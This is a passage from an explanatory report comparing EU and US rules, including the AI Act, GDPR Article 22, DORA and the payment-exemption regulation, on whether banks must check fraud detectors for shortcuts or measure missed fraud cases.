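### Who has to look for shortcuts or measure misses?

None of these rules explicitly mentions shortcuts, but the table shows how close each one comes to requiring a search for them or a count of missed cases.

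| Rule | Covers a bank's fraud detector? | Search for shortcuts | Measurement of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Normally no | Partly implied for high-risk systems, through checks on data and robustness | Accuracy required for high-risk systems, but not recall specifically |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if it alone determines decisions with significant effects | Not required | Not required |
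| US guidance, SR 26-2 | Yes, mainly at large banks | Recommended indirectly, through validation | Recommended indirectly, through comparison with outcomes |

The gap in the AI Act matters even for high-risk systems, because a developer could report only overall accuracy, which can hide the misses.

More specific financial rules come closer to requiring banks to count the anomalies their detectors miss. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have mechanisms for detecting anomalous activity in their computer systems and to test them regularly, but it does not require a particular measure such as recall.

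Under EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank may skip the second identity check for an online payment that its monitoring system rates as low-risk, but only while its fraud rate stays below a set limit. For card payments of up to 100 euros, the limit is 0.13% of the value of all such online payments. A bank that exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption for payments of that size.

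This works much like the staged limits above, because the bank loses a privilege when results get worse. However, the measure depends on people noticing and reporting fraud, and it covers all the bank's payments. A detector could lose much of its recall without the bank breaching the limit if other controls stopped the fraud or thieves made fewer attempts.
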